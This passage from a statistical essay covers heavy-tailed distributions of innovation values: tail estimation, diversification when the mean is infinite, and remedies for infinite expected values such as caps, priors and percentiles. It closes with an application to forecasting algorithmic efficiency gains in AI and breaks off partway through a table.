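Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky also offer a test that does not require T. One version divides the sum of the squared values by the largest squared value. If one case dominates, this ratio stays small, but if many cases crowd near a limit, it grows with the sample. The ratio for the ten licences is 1.2. If the tail were unlimited and had an index of 1.2, the ratio would exceed 5.8 in only 5% of large samples, so the licences again show no sign of a hard limit. Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky also prove that the Hill estimator still works under hard truncation if far more cases fall in the tail than reach the limit. Their proof assumes that cases beyond the limit remain in the sample at or slightly above T,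 as under a cap.

### Missing and incomplete values at the top

Sometimes the upper limit exists only in the data. The 2018 study by Beirlant and his co-authors includes diamonds from a mine whose recovery process can miss stones of 30 to 60 carats and leave them in the waste heap. The relevant distribution is then the one before truncation, and its mean may still be infinite if its tail index is at or below one.

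Innovation data can have the same kind of gap. For example, a survey of royalties would miss a university's most valuable invention if the university took shares in a company instead of royalties. How much this distorts the estimate depends on what the analyst knows about the missing values. Two of the ten licences are worth more than $1 million, and the table shows how the index changes when their values are incomplete or absent.

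| Information on the two largest licences | Estimated index |
|---|---|
| Exact values | 0.68 |
| Known only to exceed $1 million, handled correctly | 0.64 |
| Entered as exactly $1 million | 0.81 |
| Missing, with no correction | 1.02 |
| Missing, corrected for a limit of $1 million | 0.40 |

In the second row, the values above the boundary are censored, so the analyst knows how many cases exceed it but not by how much. The correct estimate divides the number of cases with exact values, here eight, by the sum of all ten log distances, counting the two largest only up to the boundary. This loses little information. In the fourth row, the cases above the boundary are missing entirely, and the index rises above one. The correction in the last row brings the index back below one but also below the full-sample estimate, which shows how unreliable the correction is with eight cases.

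The US-origin patents are a case of censoring because their highest range had no upper end. Scherer and colleagues' two guesses for the average in that range, $200 million and $250 million, give similar slopes because their natural logarithms differ by only 0.22, but both guesses may be far too low. In a Pareto tail with the published index of 0.43, half the patents in an open-ended range would be worth more than five times its lower boundary, and the average would be infinite. Any finite guess therefore assumes that the mean exists. Counting how many patents exceed each boundary allows the index to be estimated without a guess, but the counts contain no information about the mean of the top range.

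### Low values, failures and selection

Leaving out low values does no harm if the distribution is exactly Pareto. If a sample includes only cases above some value c, the share of them that exceeds x is

(m/x)^α / (m/c)^α = (c/x)^α,

which has the same index. Scherer and colleagues' German sample, which covers only patents renewed for the full term, would then give the right answer despite leaving out most patents.

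For other distributions, the omission changes the estimate, especially when the analyst defines the tail as a fixed share of the sample. With the lognormal of σ = 2.15, the top quarter of all patents gives a Hill estimate of 0.78. If the less valuable half never enters the sample, the top quarter of what remains is the top eighth of all patents, and the estimate rises to 0.94. Samples with different entry rules can therefore give different indices even if the underlying values have the same distribution.

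Failed projects are a more extreme case of low values. In the older study of industrial research that Scherer and colleagues cite, only 27% of projects passed all three stages and earned an adequate return. If the other 73% earn nothing, the survival function for all projects is 0.27 × (m/x)^α. The index is unchanged, so an infinite mean stays infinite. A finite mean falls to 27% of its value, which with α = 1.2 is a drop from 6m per success to 1.6m per project. A company that budgets for research needs the mean per project, but data on marketed drugs or licensed patents can only provide the mean per success.

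A sample can also favour valuable cases across its whole range. If the chance of entering the sample rises in proportion to x^b, where x is value, a true index of α is observed as α - b. If that chance doubles with every tenfold increase in value, b is about 0.3, and a true index of 1.1, which implies a finite mean, would appear as 0.8. This selection is hard to detect because the plot stays straight. In a small example, Scherer and colleagues added Microsoft late to their public companies, but they would have been much less likely to notice that an unsuccessful company was missing.

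### Values that are still growing

The tail index for the public companies studied by Scherer and colleagues fell as the companies aged. Measuring early works like a temporary upper limit, because even the most successful company has had only a few years to grow.

In the model of steady growth with random stopping, this limit rises with an innovation's age. With growth of 20% a year and a 10% yearly chance of stopping, the eventual tail index is 0.5. After ten years, however, no innovation can be worth more than 7.4 times its starting value, and the 37% that are still growing are all worth exactly that much. The mean is 4.4 times the starting value. After twenty years, the limit is 55 times the starting value and the mean is 13.8 times. The mean is finite at every age, but it keeps rising for as long as growth can continue. A patent's growth has to end when the patent expires, normally after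 twenty years, while a company can keep growing for much longer.

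## Averages, totals and portfolios when the mean is infinite

When α is below one and any upper limit on value is very high, the average value of a collection of innovations typically grows at a predictable rate as the collection gets larger, rather than settling.

### How the largest value and the total grow

Sornette derived this rate for a company with N drugs whose sales follow a Pareto distribution with minimum m. He begins with the typical largest value B, defined so that about one of the N drugs should exceed it. This means N × (m/B)^α = 1, which gives

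B = m × N^(1/α).

A typical collection contains nothing much larger than B, so he averages over the values between m and B. Stopping the integral for the mean at this point gives an average per drug of

α/(1-α) × m × [N^(1/α-1) - 1].

Multiplying by N gives the total, which is about α/(1-α) × m × N^(1/α) for large N. The largest value and the total therefore grow at the same rate, both faster than N. The table applies this method to the tail indices of the university licences, the German patents and the drugs of the 1970s.

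| Tail index α | Innovations (N) | Typical largest value | Typical total | Average per innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 100 | 1,190m | 2,030m | 20m |
| 0.65 | 10,000 | 1,430,000m | 2,630,000m | 263m |
| 0.87 | 100 | 199m | 660m | 6.6m |
| 0.87 | 10,000 | 39,600m | 198,000m | 20m |
| 1.2 | 100 | 46m | 320m | 3.2m |
| 1.2 | 10,000 | 2,150m | 47,000m | 4.7m |

With a tail index of 1.2, the average rises towards the true mean of 6m as the collection grows. With an index of 0.65, the average keeps rising without limit, and a collection 100 times larger has an average 13 times as high.

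Sornette simplifies the formula by dropping the "- 1" in the brackets. This makes little difference at 0.65, but at 0.87 with 100 innovations, N^(1/α-1) is only 1.99, so the shortcut doubles the average from 6.6m to 13m. The method also ignores the chance that the largest value exceeds B. In large collections the total follows a stable distribution, a family of heavy-tailed curves that keep their shape when independent copies are added. Its median gives averages of about 45m and 560m for an index of 0.65, and 10m and 27m for 0.87. Sornette's method therefore describes the growth well but underestimates the levels, and he says that it does not give precise numerical factors.

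If the tail index is 0.65, an analyst who values 100 licences and multiplies their total value by 100 to estimate the total for 10,000 would typically be too low by a factor of about 12. Chen and Wang note that the average tends to infinity as the sample grows, but in jumps. One exceptional success raises the average, which then falls gradually as ordinary cases accumulate, until a still larger success raises it again.

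### The share of the largest innovation

Because the largest value and the total grow at the same rate, the most valuable innovation keeps a substantial share of the total however large the collection becomes. Sornette, citing a 1971 textbook by William Feller, gives this share as 1-α, which is one third for his index of 2/3.

Later work shows that this figure is too low. Nguyen (2018), in *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples*, reports a theorem by Bingham and Teugels that, when α is below one, the expected ratio of the total to the largest value approaches 1/(1-α), which is 3 for an index of 2/3. The largest innovation's mean share of the total is always above the inverse of this, 1-α, because averaging the inverses of a varying ratio gives a higher result than inverting its average. For example, if the total were twice the largest value in half of all collections and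 four times in the other half, the ratio would average 3, but the largest value's share would average 37.5% rather than 33.3%. Sornette may have overlooked this difference.

In *Statistics of the longest interval in renewal processes*, Godrèche, Majumdar and Schehr (2014) found that the longest gap between random events, as a share of the elapsed time, has the same limiting distribution as the largest term's share of a sum. For a tail index α of 0.5, the mean share is 0.6265, compared with 1-α = 0.5.

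*Condensation Transition in Fat-Tailed Distributions* (Filiasi, Zarinelli and colleagues, 2013) explains that the sum of the squared shares averages 1-α in large collections. This sum is the expected share of the innovation that earned a dollar picked at random from the total. The largest innovation's share is at least as big as this sum, so on average it is at least 1-α.

The next table compares this bound with the mean share, calculated from a formula in Nguyen's paper. The last column gives the probability that one innovation holds more than half of the total, which Filiasi and colleagues' results imply is sin(πα)/(πα).

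| Tail index α | 1-α | Mean share of the largest | Chance that it exceeds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 64% |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 44% |
| 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 41% |
| 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 15% |

Sornette's rough calculation gave one half for an index of 2/3, closer to the true value of 0.48 than the "exact" value he preferred. For the German patents' index of 0.87, the error is a factor of two.

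As the number of innovations N grows, the largest innovation's share of total value shrinks to zero only if the mean is finite, and even then it can shrink slowly. With a tail index of 1.2, the share eventually falls in proportion to N^(-1/6), so having a hundred times as many innovations reduces it by only about half.

### Why larger portfolios can earn more and stay risky

Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, drew lessons for governments from the same eight data sets that Scherer and colleagues had assembled. They argued that a programme should not be judged a failure just because most of its projects fail, since a few large successes determine its value. A government often has to support many projects to be reasonably confident of such a success.

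To have a 90% chance of at least one innovation worth more than 1,000m, a programme needs about 200 innovations if the tail index α is 0.65, 940 if it is 0.87, and 9,200 if it is 1.2.

Scherer and Harhoff also concluded that substantial risk remains even with a large number of projects, while Sornette found that larger portfolios do better. The percentiles of the average value per innovation for a tail index of 0.65 show that both findings can be right, although they seem to contradict each other.

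| Average per innovation, α = 0.65 | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 15m | 194m |
| Median | 45m | 560m |
| 90th percentile | 455m | 5,450m |

As a portfolio grows, the whole distribution of its average value moves upwards, so even an unlucky large portfolio has a higher average than a typical small one. But the 90th percentile is still about 30 times the 10th. In a large portfolio of N projects, the total is N^(1/α) multiplied by a random quantity whose distribution does not depend on N, so adding projects increases the typical total without reducing its relative spread.

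Sornette expressed the advantage of size as a company's chance of survival, assuming that each project costs a fixed amount and that a company survives if its total sales exceed its total costs. With an index below one, this chance rises with the number of projects, whatever each project costs. If each costs 50m and the index is 0.65, a company with 100 projects has a 47% chance of covering its costs, while one with 10,000 is almost certain to.

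He used this to explain mergers, but he also presented a paradox that limits the argument. If two companies with equal numbers of drugs merge, the typical total of the new company is 2^(1/α) times that of either one, or 2.9 times with an index of 0.65. Yet in any given year, the merged company sells exactly what the two would have sold separately. This is possible because typical values, unlike means, do not add up. In a typical year, one company owns the largest success and the other has a poor year, so the merger mainly protects each company from being the unlucky one, and an investor who already owns both gains nothing from it.

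Scherer and Harhoff's conclusion about risk does not require an infinite mean. For the lognormal whose mean is ten times its median, the standard deviation of a single value is about ten times the mean. The standard deviation of the average is about as large as the mean for 100 projects and a tenth of the mean for 10,000. A programme with 100 projects would therefore face serious risk under either this lognormal or a Pareto with a low index, but a national patent system would face it only if the tail is close to that Pareto.

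Diversification also works slowly when the index is just above one. With α between one and two, the gap between the total value of N projects and its expected value grows as N^(1/α), according to Filiasi and colleagues. At α = 1.2, having 100 times as many projects reduces the relative spread of the average by a factor of only 2.2, compared with 10 when the variance is finite.

### The diversification theorem

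Sornette compared typical outcomes in large portfolios. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved a stronger result that holds for as few as two projects. Let X₁ to X_n be the values of n projects with the same Pareto distribution, independent of one another, with α at or below one. An investor divides a budget among them in fractions θ₁ to θ_n that add up to one. Then, for every x,

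P(θ₁X₁ + ... + θ_nX_n > x) ≥ P(X₁ > x).

A divided budget is at least as likely as a single bet to exceed any given value, a relation called first-order stochastic dominance. For values above the minimum m, the divided budget is strictly more likely to exceed them, even when it is split between only two projects.

A short calculation proves the case of two equal stakes with α = 1 and m = 1. Each project is worth at least 1, so the average exceeds x whenever either project exceeds 2x-1. The chance of that is

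1 - [1 - 1/(2x-1)]² = (4x-3)/(2x-1)²,

which is greater than 1/x, the chance for a single project, whenever x is above 1. For x = 5 it is 21%, compared with 20%. Counting the cases in which two moderate successes together reach the target raises the figure to 24%.

For a very large target return x, one project has to reach the target almost alone. If the budget is split equally among n projects, that project must be worth n times as much as if it had received the whole budget. A value that high is n^α times rarer, but any of the n projects could reach it, so splitting the budget multiplies the probability of reaching x by n^(1-α). For ten projects, this factor is 2.2 when α is 0.65, 1.3 when α is 0.87 and 0.63 when α is 1.2. Splitting the budget therefore reduces the chance of a very high return when α is above one.

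No such theorem can hold for projects with a finite mean. A divided budget then has the same mean as a single bet, so it cannot be more likely to exceed some values without being less likely to exceed others. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (Vincent, 2025) compares the two cases by the range of values that a divided budget is more likely to exceed. This range always includes values near zero, since it is unlikely that every project does very badly. With a finite mean, the range ends at some point, but for infinite-mean Pareto projects it includes every value.

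Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion*, compared ways of dividing a budget among projects. For independent projects with the same index, the more evenly an investor spreads the money, the better the distribution of returns, so equal stakes are best. Adding another project and reducing all the stakes equally also improves the distribution. They suggest that this may explain why venture funds invest in many start-ups even if their managers are not risk-averse. But a risk-averse fund would also invest in many start-ups if returns had a finite mean, so the behaviour is not evidence for an infinite mean.

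The theorem still holds with two features of real innovation data. If each project has the same probability of failing outright, spreading the budget still has an advantage, even when the failures are linked. If only the tail above some threshold is Pareto, an evenly spread budget is still more likely than one spent on a single project to exceed any value above that threshold.

But an infinite mean alone does not guarantee that the rule holds, because jumps between possible payoffs can break it. A gamble that pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on has an infinite mean, yet the average of three such gambles has a 76.2% chance of falling below 8, compared with 75% for one gamble.

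Projects also differ in practice, so Vincent compares a divided budget with a bet on one project picked at random, where each project's chance of being picked equals its share of the budget. He proves that the divided budget can still dominate when the projects have different distributions, provided they are independent and meet certain conditions on their tails.

### Pooling losses

The same inequality has the opposite implication for losses, because sharing them raises the chance of losing more than any given amount. Two insurers that each face a Pareto loss with α = 1 each have a 20% chance of losing more than 5m. If they share both losses equally, each has a 24% chance. Sharing halves what an insurer pays on each claim but exposes it to more claims, and the second effect is stronger when the index is at or below one.

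*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2024) examines what happens when insurers can trade infinite-mean losses. In equilibrium, insurers may swap entire losses but do not share them, whereas they would share finite-mean losses. They might still pass infinite-mean losses to outsiders who tolerate risk better.

The standard theory of risk aversion cannot rank keeping a loss with an infinite mean against sharing it, because a risk-averse decision maker's expected utility is minus infinity either way. The preference for keeping one loss comes from other measures of risk, such as the chance of going bankrupt.

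The gains and the costs of an innovation programme can both have infinite means. Chen and Wang list the cost overruns of information technology projects among quantities whose tail index can be at or below one. If both do, spreading a budget over many such projects would improve the distribution of gains and worsen the distribution of costs, and the theorem does not determine which effect is larger.

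### When these results fail

#### Dependence between projects

In an innovation race, one company's success makes its rivals' success less likely. The 2022 theorem still holds under this kind of negative dependence if the projects are "weakly negatively associated", meaning roughly that a low value for one makes low values for the others less likely.

Positive dependence between projects can remove most of the benefit of a larger portfolio. If 10,000 projects consist of 100 equal-sized groups whose members always have identical values, their average behaves like that of 100 independent projects. With a tail index of 0.65, the median of that average is 45m, compared with 560m if all 10,000 projects were independent.

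A common influence on all projects can stop the growth entirely. In one model that Chen, Hu and their co-authors studied, each project has the value

X_i = m × (Z_i + Z)/Z,

where Z_i is a random number with mean one that belongs to the project, and Z is a random number that all the projects share. For a suitable choice of distributions, each project on its own is exactly Pareto with an infinite mean. They proved that spreading the budget evenly is still best. But as N grows, the average of the Z_i settles at one, so the average value per project settles at m × (1 + 1/Z). With an index of 0.65, its median is about 3.8m, barely above the 2.9m for a single project. One technology boom or financial crisis that affects every start-up could play the role of Z. Sornette's economies of scale therefore need projects that succeed or fail largely for separate reasons.

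#### Upper limits

When the value of an innovation has an upper limit T, the average value of N innovations can grow with N only until the typical largest value reaches T. In larger collections, the average settles near the finite mean of the truncated distribution. With a tail index of 0.65 and an upper limit of a thousand times the minimum value, the average stops growing at about 90 innovations.

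An upper limit on values also makes the mean finite, which rules out full dominance, so the diversification theorem then holds over only part of the range. Chen, Hu and their co-authors proved that if every value above T counts as T, the more evenly spread budget keeps its advantage for average returns up to T multiplied by the smallest stake in the less evenly spread budget. If that stake is 10% and T is 1,000m, the result covers average returns between m and 100m.

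#### Falling quality

Sornette assumes that a company's size has no effect on its research, and acknowledges that this is restrictive. A company that funds more projects may have to accept worse ones. Suppose it ranks its projects from best to worst, and the minimum value of the jth project is m × j^(-d), so a larger d means a faster decline. If dα is below one, the typical total for N projects grows as N^(1/α-d), and the average per project as N^(1/α-1-d). The advantage of size disappears once d reaches 1/α-1.

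For an index of 0.65, the critical value of d is 0.54, which would make the hundredth project one-twelfth as good as the first. Economies of scale would remain if quality declined more slowly. For an index of 0.87, the critical value is only 0.15, which would make the hundredth project half as good as the first. When the index is as close to one as the estimates for German patents and start-ups, even a modest decline in quality would therefore cancel the gain from a larger portfolio. Othman's advice to invest in every credible deal avoids this problem only if the credible deals are numerous and similar in quality.

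## Forecasting the next innovation when the tail index is uncertain

The calculations for portfolios took α as known, but a forecaster has only an estimate, often with a large sampling error. The predictive distribution accounts for this uncertainty by averaging the Pareto distributions for all possible values of α, weighting each by the probability of that value. A predictive distribution that a forecaster holds before seeing the next case is an infinite-mean prior if its mean is infinite. The mean can be infinite even when the best estimate of α is well above one.

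### Why an estimate above one is not enough

The mean of a predictive distribution is the average of the means implied by each possible value of α, weighted by probability. Suppose a forecaster is 99% sure that α is 2, which implies a mean of 2m, and gives the remaining 1% to an α of 0.9, which implies an infinite mean. The weighted average is infinite, and it would still be infinite if the probability of the lower α were one in a billion.

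Ruling out every α at or below one looks like an obvious cure, but it often fails. For α above one, the mean is αm/(α-1), which equals m × [1 + 1/(α-1)]. If α is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 2, the predictive mean is

m × [1 + ∫ 1/(α-1) dα], from 1 to 2.

This integral diverges at its lower end, so the average of the means is infinite even though every α in the range implies a finite mean. The same happens whenever the probability density of α stays above zero all the way down to one. For the average to be finite, the density has to fall to zero as α approaches one, for example in proportion to a positive power of α-1.

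### The drugs of the 1970s

For the drugs of the 1970s, Scherer and colleagues found a tail slope of 1.22 from 23 cases. They used rank regression, but the following example treats the slope as a Hill estimate because the formulas are then simple. The log distances above the threshold follow an exponential distribution with rate α, so the probability of the data is proportional to α^k × e^(-αS). Here k is 23 and S is the sum of the log distances, 23/1.22 = 18.85. With a common prior for positive quantities, whose density is proportional to 1/α, Bayes's rule gives

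density of α proportional to α^(k-1) × e^(-αS).

This is a gamma distribution with a mean of 1.22 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The probability that α is at or below one is about 0.20. A flat prior would lower it to 0.14. Halving k to allow for the lower precision of rank regression would raise it to about 0.29.

Averaging x^(-α) over the gamma distribution gives the chance that the next drug in the tail is worth more than x times the threshold:

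P(X > x) = (1 + ln(x)/S)^(-k).

| Value above | Chance if α is known to be 1.22 | Chance if α is uncertain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thresholds | 1 in 17 | 1 in 14 | 1.2 |
| 100 thresholds | 1 in 275 (0.0036) | 1 in 152 (0.0066) | 1.8 |
| 1,000 thresholds | 1 in 4,600 | 1 in 1,300 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 thresholds | 1 in 76,000 | 1 in 9,400 | 8 |
| 1 million thresholds | 1 in 21 million | 1 in 310,000 | 67 |

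Uncertainty about α barely changes the forecast for ordinary drugs but greatly raises the chance of extreme ones, because the lowest values of α account for most of the probability far out in the tail. On a log-log plot, the slope of the predictive distribution is 1.22 at the threshold, 1 at 63 times the threshold and 0.70 at a million times the threshold. It keeps falling towards zero, so the predictive tail is eventually heavier than any Pareto tail.

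More data would not make the mean finite, but the slope would fall to 1 only at larger values. With 230 cases and the same estimate of 1.22, that would happen at about 10^18 times the threshold, far beyond the value of any drug.

### From the St Petersburg game to the dismal theorem

The previous section's gamble, which pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4 and so on, is the St Petersburg game. Nicolaus Bernoulli first posed the problem in 1713, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. Each payoff adds 1 to the mean, so the mean is infinite. Yet a player has a 75% chance of winning no more than 4. The infinite mean seems to justify paying any price to play, which almost nobody would do.

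The philosopher Alan Hájek and the psychologist Michael Smithson answer the common objection that no bank could pay the largest prizes in the St. Petersburg game. They reply that the expected payoff is infinite as long as the player gives any positive probability to the bank keeping its promise. Similarly, even a small probability that α is at or below one makes the expected value of a forecast infinite. The economist Robert Aumann argued that the prizes need not be money, and gave research "with possibly spectacular results" as one example.

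Economists found a related problem in models of growth. *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (Geweke, 2001) showed that small changes in distributions or prior information can determine whether expected utility exists. It used utility functions with constant relative risk aversion, c^(1-η)/(1-η), where c is consumption and η measures risk aversion. At η = 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) summarises Geweke's main examples. If consumption is lognormal with known parameters, expected utility is finite for every η. If people have to learn the mean and variance of log consumption from data, expected utility is unbounded unless η = 1.

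Weitzman (2009) extended this result to climate policy in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. In his main example, the logarithm of future consumption is normally distributed, but its standard deviation is unknown. Averaging over the possible standard deviations turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, whose tails fall only as a power. The value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially as the logarithm of consumption falls. Its expected value is therefore infinite, however many observations are used to estimate the standard deviation.

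Weitzman kept the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, which depends on how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. His "dismal theorem" states that this expected value grows without limit as that willingness to pay does. *From the St. Petersburg paradox to the dismal theorem* (Cato, 2020) uses a simple discrete distribution to show how similar the two problems are.

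The drug example has the same structure. The log distances are exponentially distributed with an unknown rate, and averaging over that rate gives them a power-law tail with an exponent of 23. A drug's value is the exponential of its log distance, and the exponential grows faster than any power-law tail shrinks, so the expected value of the next drug is infinite.

The infinity in Weitzman's dismal theorem comes from consumption close to zero, and risk aversion makes that problem worse. The infinity for innovations comes from very large gains, so risk aversion makes it milder. The dismal theorem is therefore not a reason to spend everything on research.

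#### Replies to Weitzman

Nordhaus answered that the theorem needs strong assumptions. Even with a heavy tail, expected utility can remain finite if risk aversion is low enough for that tail. He also objected that under Weitzman's utility function, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of an impact. And if the expected loss is infinite, a particular policy may still not be worth an infinite amount, since it may be unable to prevent the worst outcomes.

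Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepted that the relevant distribution might have a heavy tail but rejected the idea that an extra unit of consumption could ever have infinite value. He compared two distributions for warming, a Pareto with an index of 4/3 and an exponential, which both gave about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5°C. When he capped the value of an extra unit of consumption, which otherwise rose with warming, its expected value was finite under both distributions. If the cap was reached at any warming up to nearly 10°C, the exponential gave the higher expected value, so a heavier tail does not necessarily matter more once outcomes have a bounded effect on welfare.

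Weitzman (2011) replied that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technical details. *Testing the dismal theorem* estimated a tail index for the social cost of carbon, the damage from emitting one more tonne. Estimates from two of three climate-economy models did not support the theorem. Estimates from the third model supported it at low discount rates, and earlier published estimates gave it qualified support. Such a test has the same problems with sampling error and thresholds as the estimates for innovations.

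### What each remedy assumes

Several methods give a finite forecast for the next drug in the tail. If α were known to be 1.22, the mean would be 5.5 times the threshold. The table shows the forecasts when α instead has the gamma distribution above.

| Method | Forecast, in thresholds |
|---|---|
| Cap values at 1,000 thresholds | 6.0 |
| Cap values at 1 million thresholds | 17 |
| Cap values at 1 billion thresholds | 110 |
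| Exclude α below 1.1 | 4.8 |
| Exclude α below 1.01 | 8.2 |
| Exclude α below 1.001 | 11.7 |
| Ignore values with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded | 7 |
| Ignore values with less than a 1 in 1 million chance of being exceeded | 18 |
| Logarithmic utility, converted back to a value | 2.4 |
| Median | 1.8 |

#### An upper limit

When α is uncertain, the forecast depends heavily on the cap, even if the estimate is 1.22. Nordhaus suggests repeating an analysis with ever rarer events included to see whether the result converges. For the drugs, the forecast keeps rising as the cap is raised, from 6 to 17 to 110 times the threshold. If α were known to be 1.22, the same three caps would give 4.6, 5.3 and 5.5 times the threshold.

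More data would help. With 230 cases in the tail and a cap at a million thresholds, the forecast would be 5.7 instead of 17.

The forecaster also has to be certain that a limit exists. By Hájek and Smithson's argument, a 1% chance of no limit makes the mean infinite again. Weitzman objected that arbitrary limits merely replace infinity with a large number that depends on things nobody understands well. He accepted a limit only where strong prior knowledge supports it. Nordhaus thought such knowledge existed for the climate, because ice-core records suggest that doubling carbon dioxide cannot warm the planet by more than about 12°C, but nobody has a comparable measurement for the value of a drug.

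#### A thinner far tail

The Geweke and Weitzman results also apply if a forecaster replaces the Pareto tail with a lognormal one, because its σ is uncertain too. After standard Bayesian learning from any finite sample, the predictive mean is infinite even though every possible σ implies a finite mean. This happens because the probability of a large σ falls only as a power of σ, while the ratio of the mean to the median, e^(σ²/2), grows much faster.

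Weitzman notes that avoiding his result requires a prior that falls faster than any power. Such a prior may still fall too slowly to give a finite lognormal mean. For example, a prior proportional to e^(-σ) falls faster than any power, but the mean is still infinite because e^(σ²/2) grows faster than e^(-σ) shrinks. The forecaster needs either a firm maximum for σ or a prior that falls roughly as fast as e^(-σ²/2) or faster. Choosing a lognormal therefore shifts the problem from α to σ, unless the forecaster has outside knowledge of how large σ can be.

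#### A prior kept away from one

A forecaster can make the mean finite by assuming that α is at least some minimum greater than one. But each time the forecaster moves that minimum ten times closer to one, the drug forecast rises by about 3.6 times the threshold value, and it can rise this way without limit. Data on twenty-three drugs are not enough to determine whether the minimum should be 1.1 or 1.001.

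Taleb (2016), in *Stochastic Tail Exponent For Asymmetric Power Laws*, examined forecasts that allow only values of α above one. The mean rises steeply as α approaches one, so a small decrease in α raises the mean more than an equal increase lowers it. Uncertainty about α therefore raises the predictive mean if the average α stays the same.

He gave formulas for two possible distributions of α-1. With an average α of α₀ and a standard deviation of s, a lognormal distribution gives a predictive mean of

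m × [1 + (1 + s²/(α₀-1)²)/(α₀-1)].

For the drugs, with α₀ = 1.22 and s = 0.25, this is about 11.6 thresholds, twice the mean for a known α. A gamma distribution for α-1 gives a finite mean only if s is less than α₀-1, which is 0.22 here, so its forecast is infinite. The two priors have the same average and spread, and both exclude every α at or below one. Their forecasts differ because they put different amounts of probability just above one, and the data can hardly determine that amount.

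#### Ignoring very unlikely outcomes

In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring any outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000 or less. He observed that a healthy man of 56 ignores his chance of dying within a day, which was about 1 in 10,000. The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends a modern version in which the cut-off can vary between decisions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people's habits do not show what is rational, and that every order of a shuffled pack of cards is far less likely than Buffon's cut-off. For innovations, the rule works like an upper limit, so its results depend on the cut-off much as those in the table depend on the limit chosen. The rule is also doubtful where a few rare successes provide most of the value.

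#### Bounded or logarithmic utility

The earliest remedy for the St Petersburg game was to value money by its usefulness. In 1728 the mathematician Gabriel Cramér suggested that wealth beyond 10 or 20 million coins adds nothing, which makes the game's expected value finite. He also tried the square root of the payoff, and in 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed the logarithm. Karl Menger later showed that larger prizes can restore the paradox for either function, because only a utility function with an upper bound avoids it for all possible prizes.

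For the drugs, the square root of value has an infinite average, because the average is finite only if α is above one half and the gamma distribution gives about one chance in 8,000 that α is lower. The average log distance is finite and equals S/(k-1), or 0.86, which corresponds to a value 2.4 times the threshold. With only one case in the tail, k-1 would be zero and this average would be infinite too.

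The figure of 2.4 assumes that the drug is the owner's only wealth. For a government or a large investor, a gain that is small compared with existing wealth is worth nearly its full money value even under logarithmic utility. The logarithm then works much like an upper limit on the gain, set near the level of existing wealth, and the forecast could be far above 2.4. Using logarithmic utility also changes what is being forecast, from the expected money value of the next drug to its usefulness to a particular owner.

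#### Medians and other percentiles

Chen and Wang recommend methods based on ranked values instead of moments whenever an infinite mean is possible. Percentiles are finite for every α, so they need neither an upper limit nor a special prior.

| Percentile of the next drug | α known to be 1.22 | α uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 1.77 thresholds | 1.78 thresholds |
| 90th | 6.6 thresholds | 7.3 thresholds |
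| 99th | 44 thresholds | 65 thresholds |
| 99.9th | 288 thresholds | 738 thresholds |

Uncertainty about α hardly affects the median and raises even the 99th percentile by only half. But adding up the percentiles of individual innovations does not give the percentile of their total. For 100 innovations with α = 1.2, the medians add up to about 180 times the threshold, while Sornette's method puts the typical total at about 320 times the threshold.

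To forecast the total value of a portfolio of innovations, an analyst can draw one value of α from its distribution, simulate all the innovations with it, and add up their values. Repeating this many times gives a range of totals, and their percentiles are the forecast. Each run must use the same α for every innovation, because an α that is too high or too low affects the whole portfolio. Drawing a new α for each innovation would treat the errors as independent.

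Some decisions require only a comparison between two options. The philosopher Mark Colyvan proposed calculating the difference between them in each possible case and averaging those differences. If a subsidy adds $1 million to the value of every drug, its benefit is $1 million per drug, even though the mean value is infinite with or without it. The method fails if the subsidy raises every value by 10%, because the average difference is then infinite too.

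## What an infinite-mean distribution implies for future algorithmic gains

An algorithmic improvement lets a developer reach the same level of AI performance with less computation. Some improvements save a percent or two and others far more, so their sizes might have a heavy tail like that of royalties or patent values. If so, the average of past improvements could be a poor guide to the next one. The argument needs four premises:

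1. The values of innovations have a tail index at or below one.
2. Algorithmic gains follow the same distribution as those values.
3. Future gains are fresh, independent draws from that distribution.
4. No upper limit on gains is near.

Together, the four premises imply that the expected size of the next gain is infinite and that a few gains account for most of the total. The first premise has some support from university licences and the European patent surveys, but little from drugs. The other three concern AI itself, and data on patents cannot establish them. The conclusion also depends on how one measures a gain.

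### Factors and orders of magnitude

Suppose an improvement cuts the computation needed for a given performance from C to C/(1+g). The compute-efficiency gain is then 1+g, and g is the proportional gain, which is 0.01 for a 1% improvement and 10 for an elevenfold one. The compute-efficiency gains from independent improvements multiply, so forecasters usually add the logarithms of these gains and count progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

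If g follows a Pareto distribution with minimum m, the chance that the natural logarithm of the gain exceeds t is

P(ln(1+g) > t) = [m/(e^t - 1)]^α,

which for large t is close to m^α × e^(-αt). This is an exponential tail, and its mean is finite for every positive α. With m = 0.01 and α = 0.65, the expected value of g is infinite, but the average improvement adds only 0.069 orders of magnitude, which is a factor of 1.17.

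Among 1,000 improvements of at least 1% each, the expected number with g above 10 is 1,000 × (0.01/10)^α. The table uses the indices of the university licences, the German patents and the drugs of the 1970s. Its last column gives the number of improvements that would, on average, multiply to a 22,000-fold gain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and others, 2024) estimated a gain of that size for language models between 2012 and 2023.

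| Tail index α of g | Expected number above elevenfold | Total for 1,000 improvements, in orders of magnitude | Improvements needed for a 22,000-fold gain |
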